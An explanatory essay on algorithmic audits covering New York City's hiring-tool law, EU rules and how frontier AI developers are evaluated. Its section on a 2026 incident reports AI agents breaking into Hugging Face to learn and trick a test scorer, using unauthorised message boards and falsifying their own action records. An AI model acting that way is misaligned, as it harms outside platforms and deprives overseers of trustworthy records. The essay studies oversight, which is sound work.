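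Even a perfect audit of the tool would leave out the rest of the hiring process. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) followed people through a public employment agency in Barcelona, from registration to being hired. The share of women did not differ significantly between those who registered (51.5%) and those hired (49.8%), but the study found five disparities along the way. For example, the ratio at the shortlisting stage was 0.786 for jobs with mid-range salaries. The paper argues that a New York-style audit would have missed all five. This may be too harsh, since a New York audit examines the stage where the employer uses the tool, not just who is hired in the end. But it would still miss disparities that arise from how staff choose search terms or from employers' decisions after the tool has finished.

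### Who checks the audits?

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how New York City had enforced its AI hiring law over the law's first two years. The law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". The city had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible violations in the same audits.

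Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concern the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. Their employer, DCI Consulting Group, conducts such audits and had produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected. Timko and Schmidt also explain that the 32 companies came from researchers' lists of published audits. The review is therefore weak evidence about employers that published nothing, which may include the worst offenders.

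The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, 75% of them never reached the right department. One caller was told to complain to the employer suspected of breaking the law. Even with a working helpline, few applicants could know that they had grounds for complaint, because an applicant rejected by a tool usually can't tell how much weight the employer gave it.

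Six months before the review, the head of DCWP told the city council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), she also said that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to make up for this. Its inspectors could have asked the city's technology office for help in deciding whether the 32 companies had complied, but the Comptroller found that they had not.

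DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another, and promised to improve its handling of complaints and its reviews of audits. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate all the possible violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had read the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that the department had this power but rarely used it.

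The city's approach changed in 2026 under a new mayor. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), another law firm's advice to companies, reports that DCWP now has more money and staff, a new data analysis division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, with a record of aggressive enforcement at the Federal Trade Commission. Algorithmic decision-making is one of his priorities, along with pricing practices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that in October he described a strategy for AI that emphasises enforcing existing laws. More inspectors could lead more employers to publish audits, but a low ratio still wouldn't violate Local Law 144.

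The city depends on discrimination law for that. American law can hold an employer liable for a practice that disadvantages a group without good reason, even if nobody intended it. Burrows, who formerly chaired the federal commission that enforces employment discrimination law, writes in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026) that the Trump administration is attacking this protection. It is still in the Civil Rights Act, so workers can sue, but they may have to do so without the federal government's help.

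### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The European Union took a broader approach. Article 37 of its Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor assesses whether the company has met each of its duties under the Act, including handling reports of illegal content, explaining its recommendations and reducing systemic risks. The company must give the auditor access to its data and premises and answer the auditor's questions.

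Auditors distinguish two levels of assurance. Limited assurance means they did some checks and noticed nothing wrong. Reasonable assurance means they gathered enough evidence to be highly, though not absolutely, confident. The European Commission's detailed rules require reasonable assurance for these audits, the same level that the National Audit Office seeks for the British benefits department's accounts.

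The auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless it is "positive", the auditor recommends changes, and the company has a month to adopt measures or justify its refusal. The company later publishes the audit report and its response, but can remove confidential information. These requirements go well beyond New York's law, which lets an employer publish a bad result without acting on it.

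However, it is harder to say what a platform has to do to pass. An auditor can check whether a company has a public archive of its advertisements. But the Act also requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, and experts may disagree about whether a particular measure qualifies. Under the Commission's rules, the company tells the auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. An auditor who adopts those benchmarks may confirm only that the company has met a standard it set for itself.

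The Commission enforces the Act separately and isn't bound by an auditor's opinion. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for the misleading design of X's blue verification marks, a deficient archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. Auditors have to assess compliance in these three areas every year. The audits did not prompt the case, because the Commission opened its investigation in December 2023 and announced preliminary findings in July 2024, months before the platforms published their first audit reports. Later audits could help the Commission decide what to investigate next.

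### Self-assessment under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including software for choosing job applicants or deciding who gets public benefits. Before selling such a system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's standards in areas such as data quality, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

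For most uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring and benefits, the provider does this assessment itself. It examines its own documentation and quality controls, signs a declaration that the system complies, and puts the CE mark on it. An outside body must take part in assessing some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, if the provider has not fully applied recognised technical standards. An outside body also takes part in assessing many products that already needed outside approval, such as medical devices.

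New York requires an outsider to check a hiring tool but sets no standard for the tool to meet, while the EU sets standards but lets providers decide whether their own tools meet them. National authorities in the EU can later demand a provider's documents and order changes, so falsely declaring that a tool complies carries some risk. The size of that risk will depend on how often the authorities check.

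The timetable has also been disputed. The Act originally required hiring and benefits systems to meet these requirements from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest, because the technical standards providers were supposed to follow were not ready.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

In New York, an auditor can't be someone who helped develop or use the tool, works for the employer or vendor during the audit, or has a financial interest in either of them. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, and DCWP does not approve auditors or keep a list of qualified ones. The EU's rules are stricter. An auditor can't charge a fee that depends on the result, audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, or sell it related services in the year before or after the audit. But the platform still picks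 the auditor and can hire a different one the next year if it gets a harsh opinion.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that these auditors reported 7% of factories as exceeding the limit for particulates, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a random selection of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported much more honestly, and the factories they audited then reduced their pollution.

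The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging whether a platform has dealt with a systemic risk. But an impact ratio is a simple measurement too, and someone with the same data could easily recalculate it.

There is less direct evidence about auditors of algorithmic systems. Gerchick and colleagues describe an auditor that declared whether a tool had "passed" its standards, including in audits where most applicants' race or sex was unknown. None of its published audits recorded a failure. The auditor may have been lenient, or employers may not have published the audits their tools failed, and the published reports don't show which.

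In an earlier study that pymetrics funded, outside researchers examined seven of the company's models and confirmed that it had constrained them in training to avoid disadvantaging any group. Bommasani and colleagues, whose contract barred the company from editing or vetoing their work, later found disparities in many positions. The funding may not explain the difference, because the earlier study checked how the company had built a few models, while the later one measured what happened to applicants.

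### False reassurance

"Audit washing" is critics' term for using a weak audit to make a system look better than it is. In the study by Gerchick and colleagues, one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't report how many applicants were in each group. Another audit, based entirely on test data, displayed every result in green.

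Such claims can leave people worse off than if there had been no audit. An employer that would have asked a vendor hard questions may settle for the audit report, and a rejected applicant may conclude that there is nothing to challenge. An audit can mislead even when the auditor is truthful. DCWP does not specify which period the data must cover, so an employer could calculate the ratios for several periods and publish the most favorable. The summary has to explain any limit on the data, but readers would not learn about the omitted results.

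### Better audit laws

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audits in finance, health and environmental protection, and concluded that requiring audits is unlikely to be enough to hold anyone to account. They propose a national system for reporting incidents, so that auditors know where to look, and a board to accredit auditors and oversee their work. They also want protected access for auditors whom the audited party did not hire, and rules about what must happen after an audit finds a problem.

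These proposals address much of what went wrong in New York. An oversight board could have rejected an audit based on random numbers, and a duty to act would have given the 0.8 threshold some practical effect. But if only a few large firms can meet the accreditation requirements, audits become more expensive, and those firms may depend on the companies they audit for other work. Journalists and campaigners, who have uncovered many of the problems with algorithmic systems, might not qualify.

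Gerchick and colleagues also recommend some easier changes. Employers would send every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. Each audit would follow a standard format that a computer can read, and identify the exact version of the tool. Finding 116 audits took hundreds of hours. These changes would make that search faster, though they would not improve the quality of the audits.

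Defenders of early audit laws argue that nobody could have written a good one on the first attempt, and that even a weak law creates auditors, methods and evidence. Accounting developed in a similar way. The United States began requiring listed companies to have their accounts audited in the 1930s, but did not set up an independent board to inspect the auditors until 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Wright and colleagues see some of this value in Local Law 144, because it created a market for auditors and made new information about hiring tools public.

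The studies give the argument some support. Researchers found the random numbers, the missing applicants and the impossible ratios by reading reports that employers had published because of the law, and the Comptroller's staff used the researchers' lists. But a weak law improves only if somebody revises it, and auditors and vendors who build their businesses around the existing requirements have a reason to resist stricter ones. The 2002 accounting reform came after nearly seventy years and a scandal that cost investors billions of dollars, whereas job applicants rejected by a faulty tool will rarely find out.

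## How are the developers of the most advanced AI models audited?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are much harder to audit than a hiring tool, for which an auditor mostly has to check one calculation. Their models can write software and work together for days, and some of the worst risks may arise inside the companies before they release anything. Outsiders have mostly been able to inspect these developers only with the companies' permission.

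### Models, safety frameworks and incidents

People use "audit" for three different jobs, which need different evidence.

Evaluators test a model to learn what it can do and how it tends to behave. They need access to the model, preferably with its safety filters off, and enough time to design new tests. Until recently, outside evaluators often received only the final version, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model may do harm while the company is still using it internally. Testing a model also reveals little about the procedures around it, such as whether the company monitors every place where the model runs.

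An auditor can instead check whether a company follows its safety framework, a published policy on which dangers it will look for and what it will do if a model reaches certain thresholds. The auditor needs the company's test results, records of internal use and decisions, and conversations with staff. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risks of AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

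METR had seen a private version of Anthropic's risk report and many other internal records. An earlier review of a different section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions. Reviewers who see only the company's own account can find gaps in its argument, but they can't tell whether it left out inconvenient facts.

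Incident investigators have to reconstruct what happened and why. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the questions METR wants answered, including which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the models' reasoning changed and whether they tried to deceive people. Investigators should then look for the cause in the models' training and ask whether the developer's planned remedies would address it. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

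### Four levels of assurance

When a company "passes an audit", readers need to know how much the auditor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to show this.

At level 1, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines the company as a whole. At levels 3 and 4, the auditor assumes still less. At level 4, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The Decoder reports that the proposal calls this "treaty-grade" because rival countries might want such confidence before relying on an agreement.

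Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They don't yet consider levels 3 and 4 feasible. When they published the scale in January 2026, they described level 1 as the peak of current practice, so many assessments presumably fell below it.

The scale measures confidence in the auditor's conclusions. A high level doesn't mean that a company is safe, since an auditor could establish at level 4 that its safeguards are poor. The scale also makes it harder for a company to present a few days of testing as a thorough inspection. However, the levels combine several things that can vary separately. For example, an investigator may see almost every record of one incident but have no right to ask about the week after it.

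### Six days at OpenAI

The best-documented such investigation followed a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigators' findings and the terms on which they worked.

The three investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI first planned for them to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, covering the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed.

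OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and they continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, but both were out of scope. The scope also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

The company could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, while the private version had more than a hundred. The investigators could disclose the general terms of their work and say whether redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions. They took no fee but used about $400,000 in free credits to run OpenAI's models.

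A month earlier, METR had listed the access that a thorough investigation would need. The investigators got some of it.

| What METR had asked for | What the investigators got at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | Use of GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete transcripts of what the agents did | About 1,300 transcripts, most of them with small gaps |
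| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origins of the behaviour in training were out of scope |

OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators couldn't repeat the conditions of the attack to see which mattered.

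### Missing and falsified records

The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they depended on the company to find the relevant records.

At first, OpenAI gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the break-in. This selection method can mislead because it leaves out agents that used the board but stayed away from the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for any agent that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these.

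To check how complete this collection was, they picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity, though gaps in individual transcripts meant they could see only a little over 90% of it. The check was useful because it compared two sets of records instead of relying on OpenAI's word, but both sets came from OpenAI, and neither fully covered what the agents had said to one another elsewhere.

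Three people could not have read all of this. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, the full set would contain nearly two billion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 1,800 hours a year would need more than 70 years to read it.

The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over a thousand pages of analysis. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, one described a plainly malicious action without making clear that it was deceptive.

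Sol had itself taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed no deliberate lies in its analysis, but weren't confident they would have detected any.

The records were also unreliable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents had falsified some of the entries meant to show what they had done. The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but subtler falsification would be harder to find, and their search had missed at least one known case. They saw no agent succeed in rewriting its record afterwards, but couldn't rule it out.

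Auditors normally worry that the party they audit will alter the evidence. Here the agents under investigation had altered some of it, apparently without the company's knowledge. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents did this to fool the test's automated scorer and did not mention fooling people, but an investigator who relied on the transcripts would still be misled.

### Was the investigation independent?

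The investigators defend the arrangement mainly by citing their findings. They established that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's answers, but the agents had already worked out how to produce those. This matters for preventing another attack, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the motive.

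They also credit OpenAI with answering questions openly, supplying more data when they pointed out gaps, and inviting them in while its own inquiry was still under way. They feared that harsh treatment might discourage other companies from letting investigators in at all. METR acknowledges that this concern affected decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but stands by the report's substantive claims.

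Critics see that admission as part of the problem. The investigators rely on the goodwill of the companies they investigate for access to future incidents, so they have a reason to be tactful even when no one asks them to. The critics also object that the team was too small, that OpenAI's choice of dates excluded serious misconduct by its agents, and that a participant in the attack should not have analysed the evidence. They want something closer to an official accident investigation, in which the company can't choose the questions.

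The excluded questions were important. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI learned of the break-in only about a week after it happened, because its monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. The public has only OpenAI's own account of that failure and of the repairs.

The criticism weakens the findings on the agents' behaviour less. The investigators described the weaknesses in their evidence in detail, including embarrassing ones. They also described the agents' instructions, whereas Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report omitted the prompt. It seems fair to treat the work as good evidence of how the agents behaved during one week in July, but almost no evidence of how well OpenAI manages such risks.

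### What the laws require

Governments could legally require audits that now depend on a company's permission, but most of the early laws rely on disclosure instead. This table compares two state laws with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Measure | What comes under review | Access for outsiders | Who sees the result |
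|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The developer's safety framework and its own assessments of catastrophic risk | The law requires none, but the developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators | The public sees the framework and a report on each new model, possibly redacted. The state's emergency office receives summaries of the risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer's safety protocols and serious incidents | The law requires no outside audit, but sets up a state office to assess developers | The public sees the protocols. The state learns of incidents within 72 hours |
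| EU code of practice | Models that could pose "systemic risks", and how the developer handles those risks | Outside evaluators test the models, with some exceptions | The EU's AI Office receives a full report on each model. The public may get a summary |

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish and bars them from making materially misleading statements about whether they have done so. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. An outside reviewer who finds that a company ignored one of its own thresholds may therefore have found a breach of the law. But each company writes its own framework, and a vague one is harder to violate. Outsiders also have no right under the law to the records that would reveal a breach.

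Under the EU code, evaluators get their access free of charge. Fortune (2026) notes that some people read the code and the AI Act together as implying a need for independent auditors. The code comes closest to this for model tests, but a company that uses outside evaluators for those tests doesn't have its internal decisions audited as a result. The AI Office has to judge much of the rest from documents the company wrote.

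Illinois's SB 315 goes further, with annual audits from 2028. An annual auditor can check whether a company kept its commitments between releases, which no test of a single model can show. New York City's experience with hiring tools suggests that auditors might see only what a company selects, or the public only a favourable summary. An annual audit could then reveal less than METR's six days at OpenAI did.

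California's SB 813 deals with standards for auditors, and AB 1405 deals with their registration. A register would make it easier to identify an auditor like the one in New York City that used random scores, and standards would provide grounds for rejecting its work. Neither would be enough without access to the developer's records.

Brundage and colleagues, like Raji and colleagues, want a national body that oversees auditors and can withdraw their accreditation. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act had not become law by December 2026, which left the states to decide whether to require audits.

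### Evaluators inside the company

Companies have begun to admit evaluators for longer periods. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed a team of evaluators with ongoing access like an employee's. He compared its members to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

The following month, six METR staff moved into Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the company can't veto their conclusions. However, it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

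Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why independent evaluators are useful. They can examine material too sensitive to publish and tell the public what they conclude. They can also look at training and internal use, where a problem may appear long before there is a finished model to test.

The arrangement's main limitation soon appeared when METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other AI developers move faster.

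That may be a good reason, but much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very unsure how to combine it. Readers can't see this evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgement on points where experts might disagree.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, written in a personal capacity after the OpenAI investigation, Cotra (2026) argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, so outsiders are more useful if they investigate open questions as scientists would. Publishing the evidence lets other researchers reach their own conclusions and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, both of which Anthropic's redactions make harder.

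OpenAI's version is more restricted. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised access like an employee's, but OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot in November with four organisations, each with a specific task.

- Apollo Research has six people there for four months, looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to review OpenAI's internal tests of how models behave, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
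- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, and plans a separate test of the company's monitoring.
- Goodfire, which specialises in interpreting the insides of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers also consider the programme far weaker than OpenAI promised.

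Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to ask for confidential information to be removed, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can't publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain such limits as essential. The explanation lets readers give the conclusions less weight, though it doesn't tell them what was left out.

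A more basic objection is that an evaluator inside a company may become too close to it. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. METR also has few staff, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. A bank can't end a supervisor's access, because the supervisor's authority comes from the state.

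Gyges is right about authority. In Bovens's terms, METR can question Anthropic and pass judgement, but Anthropic decides how long the questioning lasts. That doesn't make embedding useless. An outsider without access could not have learned that Anthropic's July models might have crossed a threshold, and METR published that conclusion even though the company disagreed. A government could preserve this access and remove the company's power to end it.

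Apollo Research concedes that developers know far more about their own training runs than any outsider could learn. But it argues that outsiders can specialise in detecting scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend, and apply what they learn at several companies. This works only if several companies give them access. Few people have the right skills, so social ties between evaluators and developers are also hard to avoid.

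### Can auditors keep pace?

Even a thorough audit can quickly become outdated. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one month, and came out about two months after that month ended. METR's judgement on Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July came out 16 weeks later. Brundage and colleagues warn that some findings may become misleading within days or weeks.

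They recommend auditing different things on different schedules. An auditor could examine a company's management and safety culture periodically, return after a major release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and lapse when they no longer do. For example, a finding that an agent can't reach the internet would lapse if the company changed the network it runs on. Illinois's yearly audits would suit reviews of management and safety culture better than monitoring of daily changes.

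Evaluators also have far less money than the companies. According to The Decoder, Brundage's institute, AVERI, had raised $7.5 million by its launch in January 2026, towards a target of $13 million to pay for 14 staff. The credits for METR's six days at OpenAI would have used about 5% of the money AVERI had raised. An investigator who can't afford the computing has to accept it from the company or read less of the evidence.

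AI can help auditors keep up, as it did at OpenAI, but only if the auditors know how often it is wrong. They could plant known falsifications in a sample of transcripts and count how many their AI readers miss. If the readers missed 20 of 100, a clean result on the remaining transcripts would deserve much less confidence. Using models from more than one developer would also reduce the risk that the readers share a blind spot with the agents they are investigating, but the audited company would have to let a competitor's model read its records.
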